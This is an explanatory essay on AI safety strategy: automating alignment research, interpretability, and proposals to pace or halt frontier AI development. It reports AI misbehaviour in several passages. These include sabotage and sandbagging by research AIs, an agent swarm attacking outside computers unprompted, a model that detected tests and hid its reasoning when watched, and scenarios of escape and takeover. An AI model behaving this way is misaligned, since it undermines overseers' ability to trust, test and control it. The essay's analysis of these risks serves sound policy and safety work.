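The most promising route is to have AI systems do the safety research. Forethought estimates that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. If current trends continue until AI contributes as much research effort as people do, the AI contribution would then grow at least 25-fold a year. If all of that AI effort went into capability research and only people worked on safety, then after two years the AI effort on capability would have grown at least 625-fold, and the effort on safety by about 8%. If AI did both kinds of research and developers kept giving safety the same share, safety research would grow as fast as capability research.

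Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up capability research, which produces still more capable AI. In the other, people use more capable AI to get better at handling the next systems safely. He thinks the most frightening scenarios are those where the capability loop takes off while safety research still depends on slow, scarce human labor.

Carlsmith's main goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. This is an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they could also build the MVP first and use it to speed up the rest of the work. The MVP might be achievable even if unaided human researchers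 couldn't build an aligned superintelligence. This is a strong argument for trying, but even a great deal of expert-level research might not solve alignment.

People would also have to tell good research from bad. In capability research, they can often check whether a score went up. Much alignment research is more like ordinary science, where experiments show whether an idea works, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating it. Other questions are closer to philosophy, because no experiment can settle them and people have to judge the arguments. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first, then using it to improve the methods for checking the rest. For instance, automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on how well a model's behaviour on tasks people can check predicts its behaviour on tasks they can't.

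The plan could fail if the AIs doing the research are misaligned. They might sabotage their work in ways that reviewers miss, or deliberately do worse research than they can, which is called sandbagging. Carlsmith sees three ways around this. The first systems good enough to do the research might not be scheming, which he found plausible in 2025 if they resembled the models of that time. Developers might catch and correct the ones that are. Or developers might use untrustworthy systems only for research that people can check thoroughly, while preventing them from escaping or manipulating anyone. He finds this last option frightening and would first look for a different plan.

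Developers have already automated some safety research. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, current models can write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results if a person describes the task and supervises. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI agents had found training methods that reduced problems such as deception, and that the best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. These agents worked on failures that a benchmark can measure, and Carlsmith expected this part of alignment research to be the easiest to automate.

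### Choosing designs that people can understand

Developers might also avoid some of the danger by building a different kind of AI. Carlsmith points out that a research field can have a long-term goal without every AI working in it having one. An AI that runs a single interpretability experiment may not need to plan years ahead or know much about its own situation. Without those abilities, it would have less reason to scheme and be worse at it. Buterin similarly wants AI tools that respond regularly to their users, rather than highly autonomous agents.

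This assumes that the safer designs can do the work and that developers will choose them. The market has been moving toward more autonomous systems. Transformer notes that GPT-3.5 could only answer a prompt with text, while the newest models can use computers on their own. An employer who wants to automate a month-long project may not be satisfied with a system that has to ask for instructions every ten minutes.

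If developers won't choose simpler designs, researchers can try to understand existing ones. Amodei described how Anthropic found more than 30 million "features" in one of its models. Features are combinations of artificial neurons that correspond to concepts people can recognise. Researchers can also trace how features work together. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates one for "Texas", which then helps to produce "Austin". In another experiment, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with interpretability tools.

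Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, so the 30 million were a small fraction. Writing in 2025, he bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose advanced AI within five to ten years. But he also thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. On those estimates, reliable diagnosis could come at least three years too late. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in models sooner, by 2027.

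### Strengthening society's defences

Safety work can also make the rest of the world harder to damage. Buterin imagines a new virus appearing in 2042. Pocket devices detect it in the air, filters already remove much of it from buildings, and medical facilities everywhere can soon make a vaccine from public instructions. About 60% of people wear a mask when their device gives a warning and stay at home if they test positive. That is enough to end an outbreak that might have been five times worse than COVID without these defences. The response doesn't depend on knowing whether the virus came from an animal, a terrorist or an AI.

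Such defences are useful even if alignment fails or someone deliberately misuses an aligned system. Buterin suggests making the owners of computers and other equipment liable if an AI takes over that equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. The owners would then have a reason to improve their security in advance.

This view assumes that defenders can keep up with attackers. Forethought expects AI to accelerate mathematics and computer science more than drug development, which requires slow experiments. During a hard takeoff, software repairs might therefore arrive in time while vaccines were still in trials. Somebody also has to install the repairs and filters, and hospitals and governments won't necessarily work faster because research does. Good defences might stop a criminal with a stolen model, or an AI somewhat more capable than people, but relying on them against a superintelligence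 that had studied them for weaknesses would be risky.

### Making safety pay

The alignment tax is what a developer gives up, in money, time or performance, by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. If safety training makes a model 20% more expensive to run, a less careful competitor can undercut the developer. If the tax is close to zero, the developer has little reason to skip the training. The tax can even be negative when safety work makes the product more valuable.

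Amodei gives the example of mortgage lenders, who are legally required to explain their decisions. A company that can explain its model's decisions could sell to customers who can't use an opaque model. He said Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, and invited competitors who disliked this to invest in it too. The training methods that Anthropic's agents found also preserved capability, so the alignment tax appears to have been small for the problems they addressed.

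Carlsmith adds that companies need to judge AI's work in every field they want to automate, so they'll pay for better ways to judge it. But he cautions that companies may be content with methods that allow mistakes that would be unacceptable in alignment research, and that the improvements might come too late in an intelligence explosion.

The commercial argument holds only where customers want the same thing as safety researchers. A software company will pay for a model that doesn't tamper with its tests, because tampering leaves it with broken code. It has no such reason to pay extra to rule out a hidden plan that the model would carry out only after becoming much more powerful. Profitable safety research may also make AI more capable and bring takeoff closer.

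### The race to the top

Anthropic has built a company strategy on similar incentives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that the company hoped to make everybody's AI less dangerous, including its competitors', by building AI carefully itself. Other companies could adopt the safety techniques it published. Its practices would attract talented people, and competitors would copy those practices to avoid losing recruits. He calls this a "race to the top", which he says doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

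When candidates take a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, though the evidence for it here is his own account. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes the effect but worries that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead the other companies about what matters to recruits.

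Amodei admits to a "real tension" in the strategy, because a leading company has more influence over its competitors but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz's main objection is that a company that leads in order to set an example encourages others to follow it towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks this does more harm than good, because he believes even the best practices are inadequate. He also notes that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Amodei agrees this would work to some extent, but thinks Anthropic would have less influence.

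The case for the strategy depends on which effect is larger. If competitors would have advanced almost as fast without Anthropic, its example does little harm and may do a lot of good. If its models make everyone move faster, better safety practices have to compensate for the lost time. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. No law required these sacrifices, which may have delayed some capabilities. He still opposes a pause, but by November 2026 he had concluded that the industry needed to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely.

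### Whether safety research can grow as fast

All these routes depend to some degree on the weakest premise, that safety research can use more people, money and computing power as quickly as capability research can. Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train an AI on and few experts who can judge what it produces. Training an expert may take years, much longer than the few months in which a company can buy more computers.

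Suppose a safety project takes ten working weeks. AI could do nine weeks of the work almost instantly, but an expert needs the remaining week to decide whether the result is right. The project can't go more than ten times faster, however fast the AI becomes. A capability project of the same length might need only half a day of human judgement, because researchers can use a benchmark to check whether the new method works, so it could go 100 times faster. Giving the safety team ten times as much computing power would mostly produce a longer queue of results for the expert to check.

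AI could help with the checking, some safety questions have clear experimental answers, and some capability research is hard to judge, so the gap between safety and capability research might be much smaller than in this example. But the safety questions whose answers are hardest to check could be the ones that matter most, and a mistake in them may do much more harm than a disappointing benchmark score.

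Developers also have to provide the resources for automated safety research. An AI that can do excellent alignment research can usually do excellent capability research too, and a company in a close race will be tempted to use it for that. Carlsmith has no clever solution to this and says people have to invest the staff, money and computing power, do the tedious practical work, and make the time. He thinks trying to do a huge amount of automated safety research in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous. He expects automation to reduce how much restraint developers need, but still considers restraint on capability research extremely important.

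## The view that frontier development should be slowed for a time

Carlsmith wanted developers to hold back capability research even if AI came to do most of the safety research. Many people inside the AI companies now want something similar. They call it pacing, or deliberately slowing the advance of the most capable ("frontier") AI without halting it.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of the leading companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter left open when anyone should use these tools to slow down. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, identified three claims behind the request: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this automation would bring serious risks, and that having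 the option to pace development is a good way to deal with those risks. The letter doesn't argue for any of the three in detail.

The institute considers the first claim uncertain but supported by some evidence. For example, METR used a simple model to estimate that AI will do over 99% of the tasks in AI research by 2032. It is less clear whether automation has sped up AI progress so far. Anthropic's own benchmarks put its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend, but Epoch AI, an independent research group, had found no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

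### Why Amodei changed his mind

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers without being asked to. He thought a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned could do catastrophic damage.

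Amodei still believes the AI pause that people proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time, because developers would have had nothing useful to do with it. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception. Studying their alignment would have been like doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models, which he called "an almost endless gold mine of insight", do go wrong in the ways that worry him, so researchers can look for the causes and test remedies. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they gained even a year or two to work on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability.

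This argument agrees with Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who said that safety research becomes more useful as the threat takes shape. It is less convincing for other uses of the time. Governments could have trained inspectors in 2023, and companies could have secured their computers, without a deceptive model to study. The argument also implies that time is most valuable shortly before AI becomes dangerous, when a developer has the least room to misjudge how close the danger is.

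Amodei proposed three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order. Each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. However, Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators haven't received all the access this seemed to promise, because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

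Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said his company had been discussing it for weeks (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Such limits would restrict AI's capabilities, whereas Amodei mainly wants to slow its development.

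Amodei published his second essay on the same day. He still rejects a halt, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian countries to build powerful AI first. But he now wants a federal law based on risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and the government could block either. He wants US states to be free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules.

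### A pause that keeps products running

Slowing frontier development doesn't require anyone to switch off existing AI. Rodriguez points out that companies could stop building stronger models tomorrow, and people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini exactly as they do now. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doesn't count delaying the release of a finished model as pacing, because capabilities would keep growing inside the company.

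Computing power is the most obvious thing to restrict. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* explains that frontier research, training and everyday use all need a great deal of it, and that it comes from a very specific supply chain.

About a week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out several ways to do this in *How to pace the US frontier*. The simplest is a temporary pause. Each company could use its computing power only to serve outside customers, and would have to leave any spare capacity idle. It could keep earning money but couldn't train a stronger model. Inspectors would check that the computers were running finished models for real customers.

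The group thinks the US government could impose such a pause today with little preparation. It sees the pause only as a stopgap until officials have rules under which training could resume. Some progress would continue during the pause, because companies could stockpile training data to use afterwards and their engineers could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

### Dividing up computing power

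The next proposal lets some capability research continue. A company would have to devote at least 70% of its computing power to outside customers and 25% to safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making AI more capable, or 50,000 chips for a company that owned a million.

A company could abuse the customer share by selling computing power to another firm, having that firm generate training data with it, and buying the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying data generated by outside AI or training on records of their customers' use. Auditors working inside the company would check compliance with both rules and confirm that the claimed customers were real. If penalties were harsh enough, interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough.

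The safety share poses a harder problem, because much research improves both safety and capability, and companies know far more about their own work than a regulator does. The group proposes making companies publish the results and most of the code. A company that secretly used this share for capability research would pay the full cost and give the benefit to all its competitors. Inspectors could check whether the company had published its work, which is easier than judging what the work was for. They would still see the complete records, but could let the company withhold details such as the model's architecture from publication.

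A company that expects to publish whatever it uses may keep its best code out of its safety experiments, so the results may have little bearing on its best models. The group would start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to be harmless even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it only once the rules seemed to work. Even at the full 25%, the group assumes that spillover from safety research would give capability research the equivalent of another 5% of computing power, doubling its effective share.

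A fixed share also grows in absolute terms as a company adds computing power. If a company triples its computing power every year, in two years 5% of its total will equal 45% of what it has today. A cap on the quantity avoids this. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard limit on the total computing power a company uses for research and development, with a tax that rises as the company approaches it. The limit is for dangers that might appear suddenly, such as misalignment, and the tax is for broader harms that grow with capability and that society needs time to adapt to. A separate limit on any single training run would make evasion harder. Inspectors would have to measure both the total and the largest run.

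*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) suggests that such limits could work well. It models "time horizon", the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In this model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a horizon that had been doubling every six months would double once a year. But the model assumes that better algorithms require more computing power for experiments, so it excludes an explosion driven by software alone, which is the case in which a slowdown would matter most.

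### Waiting periods

Under a waiting period, a company that finishes training a stronger model can sell access to it but can't use it to improve future models until the period ends. Until then, its researchers work with the previous model. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it stops self-improvement from accelerating out of control and gives people time to study each model.

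Amodei suggests an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. The AI Futures Project suggested nine months. Anthropic has adopted 14 days as an experiment and exempts safety research.

Inspectors would need to know when each model finished training and what the company then used it for. They would have to read records of the model's activity and judge whether it was helping with AI research. The group thinks this would be feasible after some trial and error. Exempting safety research would bring back the problem of distinguishing it from capability research, so the group would drop the exemption if companies exploited it.

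Research continues with the older model during a 90-day wait, so progress isn't delayed by 90 days each time. If the newest model makes research 2.5 times as fast as people could manage alone, and the one from three months earlier makes it twice as fast, work that would take six months with the newest model takes seven and a half with the older one. If AI is improving so quickly that the speedups are tenfold and fourfold instead, the same work takes fifteen months.

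A waiting period therefore slows a hard takeoff more than a gradual one. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be rapid may accept it, since they would expect it to delay progress only a little. It also lets the public use a model before the company's own researchers do, whereas many of Field's interviewees expected secrecy. And it postpones when an AI could sabotage research or give its successor its own aims.

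### How much delay the proposals buy

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), published the day after Amodei's second essay, estimates the effects of Amodei's proposals using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Full automation of AI research here means that AI matches the best human AI researchers.

| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
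| Waiting period of 60–90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |

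The estimates for the 60–90 day period assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Lifland calls this generous, since Amodei's rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company might avoid that rule by releasing many small upgrades. The 14-day estimates assume that the wait continues throughout takeoff, which Anthropic hasn't promised.

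All these figures are medians of wide distributions. Revisions also change the model's forecasts a good deal. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its predecessor had, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI speeds up research before then. The estimated delays may change less than the dates, since they compare two runs of the same model, but they depend on the same assumptions about how AI speeds up research.

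Anthropic's 14-day wait looks short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that its inadequacy nearly left him speechless. He assumed for the sake of argument that the decisive stretch of self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude. Six waits would total 84 days, and they would delay progress by less than that because research continues during them. Lifland considers the commitment "non-negligible" and useful practice for longer waits.

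Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It may well be a substantial sacrifice for a business, but Lifland's estimate suggests it does little to hold back dangerous AI. Anthropic's smaller experiments are continuing, and the later run can use whatever they find. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

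Besides delaying, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability research to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News. It has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make theft harder. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. If this work succeeds, it will probably do more good than the two or three days.

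### A ceiling on monthly risk

Computing power and waiting times are only indirect measures of danger. The AI Futures Project also proposed a ceiling on the danger itself. The government would appoint several independent assessors and give them the same access as a company's employees. Each would estimate the chance that the company's work over the coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, and a company whose average was above the ceiling would have to change what it was doing.

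Besides examining the finished model, the assessors would want to see plans for specific situations. For example, they would want one plan for a training run that produces a far more capable model than anyone expected, and another for a model caught trying to gain unmonitored access to the company's data centre. They would also ask who has the authority to carry out these plans, and whether that person would use it.

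As an illustration, the group suggested capping each company's risk of causing a takeover at roughly 1% a month. It assumed three leading companies and a takeoff that would last 18 months at full speed, and aimed for a total risk of around 40%. If each company runs an independent 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance that at least one of them causes a takeover is about 42%. But pacing is meant to lengthen the takeoff. Over 30 months, the same cap would allow a total risk of about 60%, and keeping the total at 40% would require a cap of about 0.6%. Regulators would have to lower the monthly cap as the takeoff lengthened, or the risk from the extra months could cancel out the benefit of slowing down.

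The group acknowledges that a 1% risk is enormous. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. But the group thinks companies might struggle to meet even the 1% ceiling while AI is changing so fast.

### Whether to rely on safety cases

Assessors would base much of their judgement on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, open to outside review, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under the usual proposal, before a company deploys a model, it must convince auditors that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors aren't convinced, the company has to stop development until it has answered their objections.

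The attraction of requiring safety cases is that developers would slow down when it does the most good. With a fixed limit on computing power, much of the extra time comes early, while AI is still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have that time late in an intelligence explosion, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with alignment. A safety case can also require a more specific response than delay. If a company catches a model trying to align its successor to itself, the right response is to withdraw the model, which a slower training schedule wouldn't do. Companies would also gain from choosing safer but more expensive designs, since these would be easier to defend.

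By November the same group's blog had published a case against using this method for now. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that even if a magic box could tell whether deploying a model would directly cause harm, it would be a mistake to block only the deployments it flagged. Thieves could steal an undeployed model or the recipe for one. Companies might also test and release their models less often, so outsiders wouldn't know how capable AI had become. And rivals would find it hard to believe a company's promise to stop when things get dangerous, whereas slowing down today would show that the company is serious. He compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, where the brakes may turn out to be weaker than expected even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is.

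Wider rules could meet some of these objections. Amodei would require companies to assess security risks before training and internal use, and the AI Futures Project's risk ceiling covers everything a company does. Westover also wants broader risk assessment. His other main objection is harder to answer. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of being dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while companies pressed them to approve. Dangerous work would then continue with official approval.

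The tests of Astra show why the evidence is hard to interpret. Its testers found, as Rodriguez describes, that about half the time it could tell it was being tested, so its good behaviour might not show how it would act elsewhere. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A binding safety case might have stopped the release, but only if the regulator had required proof that the model was safe. A rule that required proof of danger would have allowed the release, given the same uncertainty.

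Another risk of safety cases is favouritism. A government could use them to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that the assessor's judgement had been biased. A limit on computing power, by contrast, applies equally to everyone, and an auditor who ignores a breach is fairly easy to catch. Westover also worries that auditors might hold development back for too long, which would delay AI's benefits and might let an adversary get ahead.

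He would therefore begin with simple restrictions. These might include a six-month waiting period, a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research, or a cap on spending on computing power for that research, set at zero or at 10% of the level at the end of 2026. Meanwhile, companies would improve their security, and researchers would develop a science of risk assessment. Lifland also prefers caps to Amodei's plan of blocking models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities. Still, he wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the risks for the public.

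Westover's order seems sensible as long as assessors can't show that their estimates are reliable. Simple restrictions will sometimes slow harmless research and fail to stop dangerous work that needs little computing power, but officials can at least tell whether a company is obeying them. Once assessors have a good record, safety cases could replace some of the restrictions.

### When to begin

The Institute for Progress proposes preparing for a slowdown but not starting one yet. Experts would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power away from that research. The company could use those resources to serve more customers, develop applications in fields such as medicine, make its models safer, or strengthen society's defences.

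AI might still improve much faster under this scheme than it does today. The institute mainly wants to keep leaps like the one in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Mythos from happening weekly or daily. It hopes that concrete thresholds will appeal to people who disagree about takeoff, since someone who thinks an explosion is impossible can accept a limit they think nobody will ever reach.

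In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, so they recommend steps that would be worthwhile even if automating AI research turned out to be harmless. Each step should target only serious and irreversible harms, interfere as little as possible with the spread of existing AI, and cost little or bring other benefits. It should also not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that is easy to misuse. Their full report recommends giving the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, building a data centre whose use outsiders can fully verify, and using the existing talks with China to work on common guidelines. They fear that without such preparation, a frightened public might demand cruder measures, such as a ban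 on new data centres.

The AI Futures Project is less willing to wait. Its members agree that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Some think it would be clearly good to begin at once, while others think it would be neutral or only weakly good. Starting early would lengthen the time before takeoff more than the takeoff itself, and it might use up some of the US lead over China. But it would also give officials practice and set a precedent, so the whole group favours trying moderate versions immediately.

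Waiting for a milestone is also risky because AI could reach a more dangerous one while people are still arguing about whether it has reached the first. The Institute for Progress estimates that AI's time horizon on software tasks doubles about every seven months. If officials needed 14 months to agree that a company had crossed a threshold and to act on it, the time horizon would quadruple at that rate. They would have to set the threshold low enough to allow for that growth.

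## The view that development should stop until safety is shown

Some supporters of pacing consider it second best. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the two months or so he expects from a waiting period. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would rather have the United States and China agree to hold AI back together. Their July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, centers on such an agreement, and they call their proposal Plan A. Researchers at MIRI had already drafted a stricter agreement, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S.

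The argument for a long halt has five steps:

1. Superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably escape human control.
2. Nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to prevent this.
3. A short slowdown would therefore leave most of the risk in place.
4. So a halt, or something close to one, would have to last for years.
5. Anyone who kept building could endanger everyone, so the halt would have to be international.

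### Why a few months might not be enough

Yudkowsky and Soares are the most confident that people would lose control. In their 2025 book they argue that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction, whoever built it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues start from this claim in the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They point out that an automatic training process sets the billions or trillions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so nobody can write a goal into the model directly. Developers also haven't solved much easier problems. Users can still trick leading models into giving answers that developers tried to block, and models lie and exploit loopholes in their tasks. These failures show that training doesn't reliably produce what developers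 want, but they don't show how likely a far more capable system would be to take over.

Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, so people can support one without sharing the book's confidence. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that misaligned AI will wipe out humanity at 10–30%, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026). But a low estimate makes a very long halt harder to justify. Someone who puts the risk at 10% presumably thinks developers will probably solve alignment in the time they have, and so has less reason to expect the work to take decades.

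In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, explained why he expects safety work to take years. Developers can't rely on testing alone, because a misaligned model may hide its faults. They may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart training with a different design. The safety measures themselves may also take time. If humans did all the research, Kokotajlo thought ten years probably wouldn't be enough, but a few years might be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed.

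Scher and colleagues are less hopeful about this use of AI because early systems might be too weak to solve the problem quickly, stronger ones would be more dangerous to build, and developers might be unable to trust either. Both groups have good reasons to expect delays, but neither can use those reasons to work out how many years the delays would last.

Lifland has tried to estimate how much the length of the slowdown matters. Ryuta Hamamoto, a columnist at the Japanese consultancy TIMEWELL, reports Lifland's figures in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026). Each figure is conditional on the United States attempting that course from early 2029. Takeoff here means the period from AI that can automate coding to AI that could take over the world. The last column gives the range of estimates from five of the scenario's six authors.

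| Course of action | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
| Leading company spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| US regulation, without sabotage of China | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| Sabotage of Chinese AI to gain time for safety | About 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
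| Plan A | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |

On these figures, the risk of takeover is 75% in a race, 60% if a company slows down voluntarily, and 28% under Plan A. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than the other courses in the table. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want governments to prepare for a longer one in case five years is too short.

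Companies are unlikely to wait that long on their own. Qubit reports that Kokotajlo polled about 100 people, about 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies. He asked how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were three months and a third of that lead, which leaves one month for safety. The poll was only a show of hands, but many of those present had first-hand knowledge of the companies.

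One country can't pause for very long on its own either. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next competitor might need a couple of years.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, AI is on course to automate all AI research in 2030. In 2029 the US president proposes a joint slowdown, and China accepts. Chinese leaders have their own fears about unemployment, unrest and rogue AI. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, points out in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that they are also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them.

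The first year's measures are crude but easy to check. Owners of large data centres and chip factories declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. Nobody may train a new model during this time, but people can keep using existing ones. Meanwhile, inspectors fit data centres with devices that would reveal any training. Most other countries join the agreement.

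Research resumes in 2030, but governments slow it whenever they need more time to be confident about safety. Companies have to publish nearly all their AI research, so dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. Customers' use of AI stays private.

Governments also try to keep progress reversible. They prefer larger training runs to better algorithms because they can switch off a data centre but can't recall a published algorithm. China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, the US and Canada would try to seize the Chinese machines, and China would destroy them first. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. A renewed race would therefore start without some of the computing power accumulated since 2029.

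AI keeps improving until 2035, when it equals or surpasses the best human experts in every field. Governments then hold it at that level for about five years while researchers work on alignment, testers constantly try to break the safeguards, and AI systems of different origins monitor one another. During those years, AI and robots do about 85% of all work, measured by economic value, and the government shares the proceeds among citizens.

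By 2040, researchers in the scenario can train AI to have trustworthy aims and check that they have succeeded. Regulators gradually permit more capable systems, and people hand over so many institutions to AI that they can no longer shut it down. If alignment were still unsolved in 2040, the pause could continue indefinitely. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that even with Plan A, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%.

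### Plan S

Scher and colleagues would stop much earlier. They would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the proposed limit. Anyone who owned chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

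Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better algorithms for general-purpose AI, though they admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. Each year, such research has cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three. After five more years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would achieve what takes 243 times as many operations today, or about 2.4 × 10²⁶. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues don't want anyone to monitor those. They would rather restrict the few thousand or tens of thousands of people with the skills to do the research. Governments would check on these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

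Members of the agreement would control chip exports to countries outside it and impose sanctions on any that tried to build superintelligence. If sanctions failed, members could disrupt the project by other means.

### Where the plans differ

Both plans let people keep the AI they already have, and Plan S also allows new systems for particular jobs, such as driving cars. The plans differ most over AI that can do AI research. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anybody builds it. Once it exists, governments have to control how people use finished models as well as which models they train, and that requires much more intrusive inspection. The AI Futures Project wants it built under supervision, because expert-level AI could do most of the alignment work. Plan A therefore depends on getting honest work from systems that people don't yet fully trust.

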